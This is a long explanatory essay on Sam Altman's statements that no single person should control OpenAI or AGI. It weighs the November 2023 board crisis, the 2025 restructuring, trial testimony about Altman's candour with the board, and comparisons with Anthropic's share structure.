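# Sam Altman's claim that no one person should control OpenAI or AGI

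## What Altman said, and the board crisis behind it

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In March 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether he trusted himself with the power that would go to whoever first built AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary). Altman answered that no one person, himself included, should have total control over OpenAI or AGI. He then conceded that his board's legal power to fire him had not worked when the board tried to use it. Understanding his answer requires knowing how OpenAI was organized at the time and what happened there over five days in November 2023.

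### A nonprofit on top of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary, with a cap on investors' returns, to raise capital, and Microsoft pledged $1 billion around the same time. The nonprofit stayed in charge. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* reports that the board of directors ran the nonprofit, which controlled the business through a wholly owned company called OpenAI GP LLC. Microsoft had a minority economic interest in the business. This structure lasted until OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

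In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and fire the chief executive. OpenAI's directors could also hire and fire the chief executive, but they answered to no shareholders or other owners, as Fortune (2023) described it during the crisis. Under OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles, the company owes its "primary fiduciary duty" (its duty to act in someone else's interest) to humanity, which cannot vote for directors. Altman told Fridman much the same thing, that a nonprofit's directors answer only to themselves unless someone puts other rules in place.

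Altman mentions super-voting shares in several of his statements because they are a common way for a technology founder to become impossible to fire. Each carries many votes, so a founder can control a company while owning little of it. Facebook, now Meta, is the standard example. Morningstar's *How Facebook silences its investors* gives older figures of about 2.4 billion ordinary shares with one vote each and about 440 million special shares with ten votes each, for a total of 6.8 billion votes. The company's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controlled about 392 million of the special shares, or 3.92 billion votes. He therefore had about 58% of the votes with about 14% of the shares, enough to win any simple-majority vote, including the election of the directors who could dismiss him. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal to abolish the arrangement,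 puts his voting power at more than 61%.

The body at the top of OpenAI was a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, so nobody could have held super-voting shares in it. Altman told audiences truthfully that he had no such shares, but they would have been of little use to him there.

### "The board can fire me"

Altman made the claim on 22 June 2023 at the Bloomberg Technology Summit in San Francisco. The journalist Emily Chang told him he had an incredible amount of power and asked why people should trust him. "You shouldn't," he replied. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*, a list of quotations from the event, gives the rest of the reply: "No one person should be trusted here." He added that he had no super-voting shares and that the board could fire him, which he thought was important. He said the technology and its governance belonged to humanity as a whole, and that people should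 not trust one company or one person with it. Robison (2023) reported that, at the same event, he brushed off his lack of equity in OpenAI by saying he already had enough money.

Analytics India Magazine's *Sam Altman Already Knew He was Going to Get Fired* includes one more sentence from the exchange, in which Altman adds that the board, over time, "needs to be democratised to include all of humanity." Fast Company Middle East's list does not include this sentence, so its exact wording is less certain than the rest. Nine months later, Altman similarly told Fridman that he would like OpenAI's board to answer to the world as a whole, as far as that was practical. He did not describe how this would be arranged on either occasion.

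In his June reply, Altman argued that nobody needed to trust him because the board could remove him. The board tested that claim about how OpenAI worked less than five months later.

### Five days in November 2023

Altman told Fridman that the board had by then shrunk from nine members to six over about a year, and that the members could not agree on whom to add. The six were Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

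On Friday 17 November the last four of these directors removed Altman as chief executive and from the board. The board wrote in its announcement (OpenAI, 2023) that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it, and that this had hindered its ability to do its job. It gave no examples. Brockman lost the chairmanship and soon left the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

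By his own account, Altman at first accepted the decision and thought the board was entitled to make it. By Friday night he was talking to people about a new research effort. That same evening, OpenAI's executives told him they meant to fight. On Saturday morning two directors called to ask about his coming back, and he began to set terms, including new board members. The talks continued through the weekend, but on Sunday evening the board instead chose another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.

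Much of what followed depended on an offer from Microsoft, which had reportedly put more than $13 billion into OpenAI. Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research unit and, according to the employees' letter quoted in City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns*, had jobs there for everyone at OpenAI. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in May 2026 that he had wanted to prevent the collapse of OpenAI and, with it, of Microsoft's investment.

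In the letter, employees told the directors that they were incapable of overseeing OpenAI and threatened to leave en masse unless they all resigned and Altman returned. Early reports counted about 500 signatures. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, leaving three directors holding out, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

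At this point, formal control of OpenAI no longer matched practical control. Formal control is what the legal documents let someone decide, and the board had all of it, since no employee or investor could overrule the dismissal. Practical control is what a person can actually bring about or block. If the signatories had carried out their threat, the directors would have kept full authority over a company of 23 people. Altman did not need a single vote to get his job back, because his colleagues would leave if he did not return and a rich partner was ready to hire them.

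On 21 November the board agreed to take him back, and OpenAI announced it the next day. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Capital Brief's *OpenAI names new initial board with Sam Altman as CEO* noted that D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had fired Altman to stay on. Microsoft got a non-voting observer. Altman told Fridman that the old directors had suggested Summers, that he had thought of Taylor himself earlier, and that there had been no time for a rigorous process. Both Altman and the outgoing directors therefore had a say in the new board. Altman did not regain his board seat until the following March.

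### The outside review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the affair. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, which is a reason for some caution about the review's independence. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI released a summary in March 2024 but kept the report private, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) recorded.

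According to the summary OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that Altman was dismissed because trust between him and the old board had broken down. It did not trace the decision to worries about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It concluded that the board's announcement had described its reasons accurately. It also criticized the directors for acting quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilize the company.

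The lawyers found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal." The second finding means only that the board didn't have to fire him. It doesn't show that the board was wrong to do so, since a board with discretion may remove a chief executive even when his conduct doesn't require it. The review establishes that the board had the power to dismiss Altman, and that the decision was reversed in less than a week for reasons other than a legal defect.

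### "The board did have all of the power there"

Altman's account of the episode changed between January and March 2024. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Brad Stone of Bloomberg reminded him that he had said the previous spring that the board could fire him. "The board did that," Altman replied. *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’* (Pringle, 2024) quotes him as calling the decision wild and confusing, "but this is the structure", and as insisting that the board "did have all of the power there." Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, then interrupted to explain that pressure from employees had brought about his return. Altman said that by threatening to leave, employees had risked the equity that made up most of their wealth, and he took this as proof of their commitment to the mission. It may have been, but Microsoft had offered to match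 their pay, and people with most of their wealth in OpenAI also had a financial interest in seeing the company steady again.

As a description of Friday 17 November the Davos answer is fair. It does not fit the Wednesday after.

### The answer of March 2024

Two months later, near the end of a long interview, Altman gave Fridman a different account (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*, 1:37:59 to 1:41:29). Fridman said that whoever builds AGI first gets a lot of power, and asked, "Do you trust yourself with that much power?" After a pause, Altman replied with a principle, a concession, a disclaimer, a demand and a prediction, which each need different evidence.

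Altman said he "was going to say", and still believed, that it was important for neither him nor "any other one person" to have "total control over OpenAI or over AGI". He wanted "a robust governance system." His statement is about how control should be arranged, and it doesn't establish how much control he had.

Altman recalled that he had not fought the dismissal at first but later "clearly did fight it", which he thought he could justify. He then granted, as many people had observed, that the board "had the legal ability to fire me", but "in practice, it didn't quite work", and he called that "its own kind of governance failure." He added that it was now harder for him to look Fridman in the eye and say that the board could just fire him, the assurance he had given Emily Chang. He did not deny that the board had the legal power, but he no longer offered it as a reason to trust the arrangement.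 This admission is the most informative part of the answer because it ran against his own interest.

Early in the same interview he had made nearly the opposite complaint, that a nonprofit board has a great deal of power and answers to no one. The two complaints are compatible because in 2023 nobody could lawfully overrule OpenAI's directors, but the staff and Microsoft together could make their decision impossible to carry out.

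Altman went straight on to say that he still did not want super-voting control over OpenAI, "even after all this craziness", and that he had never had it or wanted it. OpenAI's founders had fallen out in 2017 over who would control a for-profit version of it. But Altman's denial covers only formal control, which did not decide the outcome of the crisis he had just described.

Altman said that no company should be making these decisions and that governments needed to put "rules of the road in place." He expected critics such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to accuse him of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect an established company from its rivals, and said he was willing to be misunderstood. He had also called for regulation at the Bloomberg event, where he proposed certification, external audits and safety tests for models above a high threshold of capability.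 These requests don't restrain anyone at OpenAI until governments act on them.

Finally, Altman said he did not think any one person would control AGI, because it was "too big of a thing now" and was spreading through society in a healthy way. This reason is rather weak, because a handful of people can decide what the leading laboratory builds and when it releases it, even if millions use the technology.

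When asked "do you trust yourself?", Altman didn't say yes or no. He said he had made plenty of bad decisions for OpenAI and a lot of good ones, and was proud of the record overall. Fridman said that a leader might stir up the masses to override a board, but that it could also be healthy for people to keep a board from becoming too powerful. Altman agreed that a balance of power was a good thing.

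### What short versions drop

TweakTown's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman was asked if he trusts himself* quotes the principle, the disclaimer, the demand and the prediction at some length, and calls the reply honorable. It omits the concession and everything about the board's failed attempt to fire him, so Altman comes across as a powerful man modestly declining power. In the concession, he admits that the one safeguard he used to point to had failed the only time anyone tried it. The answer has also been quoted selectively against him. In May 2026 lawyers for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, played the concession to a jury, as The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026) reported.

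Even the full wording is weaker than it seems, because it rules out only "total" control, which almost nobody has over a large company. Zuckerberg holds more than 61% of Meta's votes, but he lacks total control in the strict sense because courts, regulators and duties to other shareholders limit what he can do. A chief executive whom no board could in practice remove would also lack total control if someone else could block some of his decisions. Altman could therefore hold a great deal of power over OpenAI without contradicting the principle as he stated it.

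Near the end of the answer, Altman said more strongly that no one person "should be in control of an AGI, or this whole movement towards AGI." This time he did not limit the claim to "total" control, but he also did not mention OpenAI. Taken at his word, he ruled out any one-person control of AGI, but for the company he ran, he ruled out only total control and super-voting control.

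## The case that OpenAI keeps control out of one person's hands

Altman and OpenAI can answer the events of November 2023 by arguing that the founders refused to let one man control AGI six years earlier, and that the company's current rules give no one, including Altman, enough votes to control it. Emails from that earlier time and signed legal agreements support much of this case.

### The quarrel of 2017

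Altman proposed a check on individual control before OpenAI existed. In November 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk, who became the nonprofit's largest early donor, suggesting a board of the two of them, Sutskever and two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI (2024) published this email and much of the founders' later correspondence to rebut Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI chose the messages and redacted parts of them, but they record what people wrote at the time.

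By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded they would need billions of dollars for computing power. They agreed with Musk to create a for-profit company, then spent about six weeks negotiating over who would control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own most of the shares. Shivon Zilis, who acted as go-between, told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60%.

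Musk set out his terms for the board in an email of 13 September. He would appoint four directors, while Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that "this will change quickly." He expected the board to grow to 12 members and probably 16, when his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. He added that if everyone else they had invited onto the board opposed them, they should probably lose.

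Musk answers the charge that he wanted to rule OpenAI by saying his control would have been temporary, and this email supports him. He wrote it more than eight years before the trial, so he was not trying to persuade a jury. But he also proposed that new directors could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Once he had filled his four seats, any two of his appointees could have preserved his majority by blocking new directors.

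On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman, who had been close to accepting Musk's terms, sent him and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that he might keep that control whatever he currently intended. They wrote that one of OpenAI's goals was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

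Musk had told Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because a company on its way to AGI would matter more than any individual in it. The staff revolt of November 2023, in which employees threatened to quit, suggests that Musk had a point, at least for a company that hasn't reached AGI yet.

Sutskever and Brockman also criticized Altman in the email. They credited him with acting as a counterweight to Musk and with standing his ground on control when they had been ready to ignore the question. But they wrote that they could not fully trust his judgment because they did not understand what he wanted. They said his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked why the title mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of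 mistrust* treats these passages as evidence that both men had serious concerns about Altman as early as 2017, six years before Sutskever voted to fire him.

Musk replied nine minutes after the email arrived that discussions were over, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. The emails show two founders raising objections and asking for a meeting that day, and Musk breaking off the talks. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) overstates the founders' part by saying that negotiations ended when they refused Musk full control. Still, the founders did not give in afterwards, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

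Altman told the story again in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's case against OpenAI. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports his testimony that the founders started OpenAI partly because they didn't think one person could be allowed to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he also said Musk had promised that he would want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect. Altman recalled that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said that maybe it should pass to his children.

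Altman's recollections should be treated with care because he was a defendant whose job was at stake. He also had a personal interest in 2017, when he and Musk both wanted to be chief executive. Turning Musk down kept control out of one person's hands, but it also kept the job open for Altman. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's founders worried about one-person control long before anyone accused Altman of it, and that they would risk losing their largest donor over it, but it is much weaker evidence of how Altman would respond to limits on himself.

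### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI's present rules come from a restructuring that began with a plan to loosen the nonprofit's control. In an October 2024 funding round, OpenAI promised investors that it would turn its business into a more traditional for-profit company by late 2026. Under the plan described in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025), the business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The corporation would run OpenAI's operations, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

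The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated its nonprofit, and California, where OpenAI operates, have legal authority over charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024. Her office represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that OpenAI's initial proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

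In February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board refused. OpenAI's executives then reportedly considered giving the nonprofit special voting rights to help it block hostile bids. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta.

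Critics doubted that the nonprofit would have much control in practice. Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter from a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers and advocates, pointed out that the nonprofit had until then managed the business directly, under an agreement that put the mission ahead of profit. A controlling shareholder can usually do little more than choose directors, and the directors of a public benefit corporation may balance the mission against investors' returns. The letter asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI spell out the nonprofit's powers.

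OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October, and Delaware announced its own conditions the next day. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received about 26% of the equity, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. If votes had followed ownership, the nonprofit would have had slightly fewer votes than Microsoft.

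The Foundation instead controls the company's board through special Class N shares. These give the Foundation's directors the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC. The shares also let them remove those directors, though the memorandum does not describe that power as sole. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explained that the Foundation would keep these powers even if it sold its entire 26% stake. She describes the nonprofit's control over the board's membership as almost complete, which carries some weight because she belongs to a coalition that has criticized the restructuring.

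OpenAI Group PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or issue more Class N shares. With some exceptions for an existing class of stock, it also needs approval to create shares that vote on directors. The company's board therefore could not give Altman Zuckerberg's kind of voting power without the Foundation's written approval.

The Foundation's directors may also give up the Class N shares. They must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before they agree to a change of control or weaken the Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the proposal, but he has no automatic veto.

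The strictest conditions the attorneys general secured concern safety. When the directors of OpenAI Group PBC decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model and halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

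Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, told LAist that it was unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee a company in this way, and that the committee would have a "pretty active role" under the agreement. This rule comes closer than any of OpenAI's others to what Altman said about AGI, because it lets people other than the chief executive stop a release he wants.

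These formal controls are strong. OpenAI cannot end the California memorandum without the state's consent, and no individual holds the shares that choose the board. Still, OpenAI's leaders first proposed to remove the nonprofit's oversight, and kept it after two attorneys general intervened. Their original plan would have given power to the new company's directors and shareholders, not to Altman personally. But it would have removed the one body he had pointed to when he told people he could be fired.

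### What Altman owns

Altman holds no super-voting shares and no direct equity in OpenAI, though he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called this interest a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" in a Vanity Fair interview published on 5 October 2026.

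In the same interview, Altman said that having no equity had been a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people don't think about the world that way, and that he wished he had just taken the stock. The interviewer asked whether he did the job for power instead. Altman said that this "would be closer to true", and then talked about wanting to have the most interesting and impactful job in the world and to leave a mark.

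His complaint has some merit, because people understand a chief executive who wants to get rich, but they wonder about the motives of one who takes no shares, as Altman's co-founders already did in 2017. Without equity, he has little to gain financially from putting the share price ahead of the mission. But his lack of equity has almost no bearing on who controls OpenAI. His power comes from his job, and the Class N shares would still carry the right to choose the directors if he owned a tenth of the company.

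### How Anthropic divides its votes

OpenAI's arrangement looks even better compared with that of its closest rival, Anthropic. Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, which published the filing for its initial public offering (IPO, the first sale of a company's shares to the public) on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the company's five classes of stock.

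A company owned by the seven founders will hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything that shareholders decide. The share pays nothing, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. Public shareholders will split the other 49.9%, however many shares they buy. The founders can therefore keep their votes even if they give away nearly all of their wealth in Anthropic.

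Anthropic also limits its founders' power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another single share, Class T, which lets its trustees elect a majority of the board. The founders help elect only the remaining directors. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The founders' share disappears once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days.

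No single person controls Anthropic under these rules, so it also satisfies Altman's principle as he stated it. But Anthropic's founders, acting together, have a guaranteed majority of general votes. Nobody who runs OpenAI has anything similar, and Altman can fairly claim that as an advantage. However, the Class T share gives Anthropic's trust no financial stake, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's equity was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The Foundation has more money for its charitable work when OpenAI's value rises, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

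### The plan to go public

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 but has not hurried to list. In September, Altman told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public", and he ruled out a listing that year (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Brockman said in early November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

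By 1 December the IPO was expected in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

Altman told Vanity Fair that a nonprofit would still govern OpenAI after the listing and that the mission would come first, even if the share price fell a lot. The California memorandum supports this, since the Foundation keeps its powers for as long as it holds the Class N shares, and a listing does not by itself end those powers. Not For Private Gain has still asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that these powers and the Safety and Security Committee's contractual rights will survive. The request is reasonable because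 OpenAI's need for capital led to the for-profit plan of 2017, the capped-profit company of 2019 and the restructuring of 2025.

### From one person to a few companies

In 2026 Altman gave much more weight to his earlier warning against trusting a single company with AI. On 8 June, as news of the IPO filing came out, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), a plan for the company. They wrote that they did not want to see power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals" (quoted by ThePrint).

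According to MoneyWeek's *OpenAI starts IPO process with SEC filing*, they argued partly on practical grounds that concentrated power has historically made societies fragile, while spreading it makes them more resilient. One of their three main goals was to give everyone on earth an AGI. They also wanted everyone to have a chance at a meaningful share of the wealth that AI creates. O'Brien (2026) noted that Altman had met Senator Bernie Sanders the week before. Sanders wants the public to own half of companies such as OpenAI, which would spread power much further than the plan does.

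Altman returned to the theme on 23 August in an interview with the podcaster David Senra. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports his fear that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI and everyone else would lose their say. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," Altman said. He also worried that people frightened of AI's dangers would give up a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a reference to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants governments to have more power over AI. This is a change of emphasis from March 2024, when Altman's own remedy for concentrated power was for governments to set the rules.

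The wider principle is harder for OpenAI to meet than the original, because OpenAI is plainly one of the few companies in question. Altman mostly proposes to meet it by giving people access to AI. Access can increase people's real power over their own work and lives, but it gives them no say in what OpenAI builds. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, goes further, since anyone can then run and modify the model without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI did this with two models in 2025, but as of August 2026 it had kept its most powerful ones closed.

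## The case that Altman held the control he disclaimed

Altman's critics can accept everything in OpenAI's legal documents and still argue that he had practical control of the company in November 2023. On this view, a chief executive doesn't need special shares to control a company if the staff and the main investor will side with him against the board, the directors depend on him for information, and he has a say in who replaces them.

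Altman had spent 2023 telling governments and journalists that OpenAI's board could keep its leaders in check. Within weeks of the crisis, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who warns that AI could threaten humanity's survival, summed up the argument: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad" (Guest and Meaker, *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, 2023). Ord's wording is slightly loose, because the board did fire Altman but couldn't make the decision last, which is nearly as bad as being unable to fire him if the board is meant to be a safeguard against a dangerous chief executive.

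### What the directors knew

Tasha McCauley joined the nonprofit's board in November 2018 and voted to fire Altman five years later. In video testimony at the Musk v. Altman trial, she said she had at first been cautiously optimistic about a structure designed to resist pressure from investors. But the structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed, and by 2023 she and her colleagues "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," Piedmont Exedra reported. She described resistance to oversight, lies and "repeated crisis events" that she blamed on Altman's behavior.

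Helen Toner had made the same complaint in May 2024 on a podcast, The TED AI Show. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. Her best-known example is that the directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. She said the board took so long to act because Altman could offer an innocuous explanation for each incident.

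In October 2023, Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. She says Altman responded by lying to other directors to get her off the board, while they were already discussing whether to fire him. If she is right, he misled directors to try to change the membership of the board that supervised him.

The directors learned much of what they knew from Altman's subordinates. Toner testified that the board's deliberations began partly because Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, came to her with his concerns. At the board's request, he then assembled a 52-page document. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports his testimony that he spent about a year collecting evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", and that Altman had undermined executives and set them against one another. Sutskever told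 the court that this conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe AGI. He and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had also discussed Altman's removal "for a long time." Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner when they attacked Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

Altman denied the charge, telling the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He also said he felt bad about the misunderstandings (Luciano-Adams reported both remarks). When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been some time in his life when he had not.

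A 16,000-word New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz covered the same material in April 2026. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), the reporters drew on memos by OpenAI staff that amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations." Sutskever wrote some of them, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote others. Both men now run competitors of OpenAI, which is a reason to be careful with what they say about Altman today, but they compiled the memos while they still worked for him.

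Several people who worked closely with Altman independently came to distrust him, and three of them said so in sworn testimony. According to OODA Loop, Bret Taylor, the new chair, also said WilmerHale's review had found that the old board acted in good faith. Together, these are good evidence that the directors believed they could not rely on Altman's word. The evidence that he deliberately deceived them is weaker, because WilmerHale's report is still private and most of the public accusations describe a pattern with few dated examples. Whatever he kept from the board, its members found out enough to dismiss him.

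Musk's lawyers also raised Altman's investments in companies that do business with OpenAI, which a board can police only if it has reliable information. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports, from Musk's counsel and trial evidence, that Altman owned stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as the fusion firm Helion and the chipmaker Cerebras, which have signed multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. Even if Altman has almost no financial interest in OpenAI's share price, he has one in what OpenAI buys and from whom.

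### Why the dismissal did not last

The Verge reports that Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive, switched her support to Altman almost at once, although her concerns had helped bring about his dismissal. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours between Sunday evening and Monday morning.

One of their exchanges became the trial's most popular joke. Altman, shut out of a meeting about his future, asked Murati whether things were "directionally good or bad" and added that Nadella and others were anxious. She replied that they were "directionally very bad", The Ringer reported. The exchange is evidence both for and against his control. Altman had a source inside the room and Microsoft's chief executive waiting for news, but he wouldn't have needed to ask if he had been in command of events.

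Altman's defenders reply that nobody forced the employees to threaten to resign, and no one has shown otherwise. McCauley did testify that the directors heard reports of Altman and Greg Brockman phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup." If those reports were accurate, the two men helped start the revolt, but more than 700 employees still made their own decisions to join it.

Not all of them signed because they had confidence in Altman, however. Sutskever signed the letter within days of voting to fire him, and Ortutay and O'Brien report that he said he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. He still believed Altman had lied. People in his position were choosing between Altman and the collapse of OpenAI, and Microsoft's job offers made the collapse believable. The directors' plans were not reassuring either. Sutskever confirmed that after the dismissal the remaining directors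 met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership.

A better defense is Lex Fridman's suggestion, on his podcast, that people should be able to stop a board from becoming too powerful. OpenAI's directors had been able to oust the chief executive without consulting the company's largest investors, and Fortune (2023) noted criticism of the structure that allowed it. Employees who can resist such a board are a real check on its power. But they restrain the chief executive only when they turn against him, and in November 2023 they overrode the board, the one body whose job was to restrain him.

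The dismissal may also have failed because the directors handled it badly. WilmerHale criticized their haste, and witnesses at the trial accused them of following bad legal advice. *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) reports that experts put more of the blame on poor governance. A board that had explained itself to the staff and spoken to Microsoft first might have prevailed. One attempt isn't enough to show how much of the failure was due to Altman's position and how much to the directors' mistakes.

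### Choosing the new directors

The critics have better evidence for their claim that Altman helped choose his own overseers. On 21 November 2023, while negotiating his return, he discussed possible directors by text with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Brad Smith. Almost all of the thread became public at the trial, and GeekWire describes it in detail. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

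By evening Altman had proposed a board of Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Smith thought Summers was too "mercurial" and too risky. Altman wrote that he would accept Summers, added "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked the Microsoft executives whether they could live with it. Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night. The next day OpenAI announced the board Altman had proposed.

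In court, Molo pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which included the departure of the original board and new directors whom Nadella would approve. When OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt questioned him afterwards, Altman said the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussions and that the board was free to ignore Microsoft's suggestions.

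Both men are right about the law, since only the old directors had votes. But they voted under the threat of losing almost the entire staff, and after the candidate for chief executive had cleared the names with an investor that had no right to choose directors. Still, the texts show that Altman compromised. He gave up his own board seat, accepted a director he evidently had doubts about, and left D'Angelo, who had voted to fire him, in place. He couldn't choose the board freely, but he could reject one he disliked by refusing to come back, which gave him more power over his supervisors than an employee usually has.

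The review of Altman's dismissal strengthens the critics' case. Taylor and Summers, two of the three people on Altman's list, chose WilmerHale to conduct it. On 8 March 2024 the board followed the review committee's recommendation and declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman. Altman became a director again, and OpenAI announced the election of new directors at the same time. A board that wanted to show its independence from Altman could have asked people from outside the November settlement to oversee the inquiry, though the review's findings could still be true.

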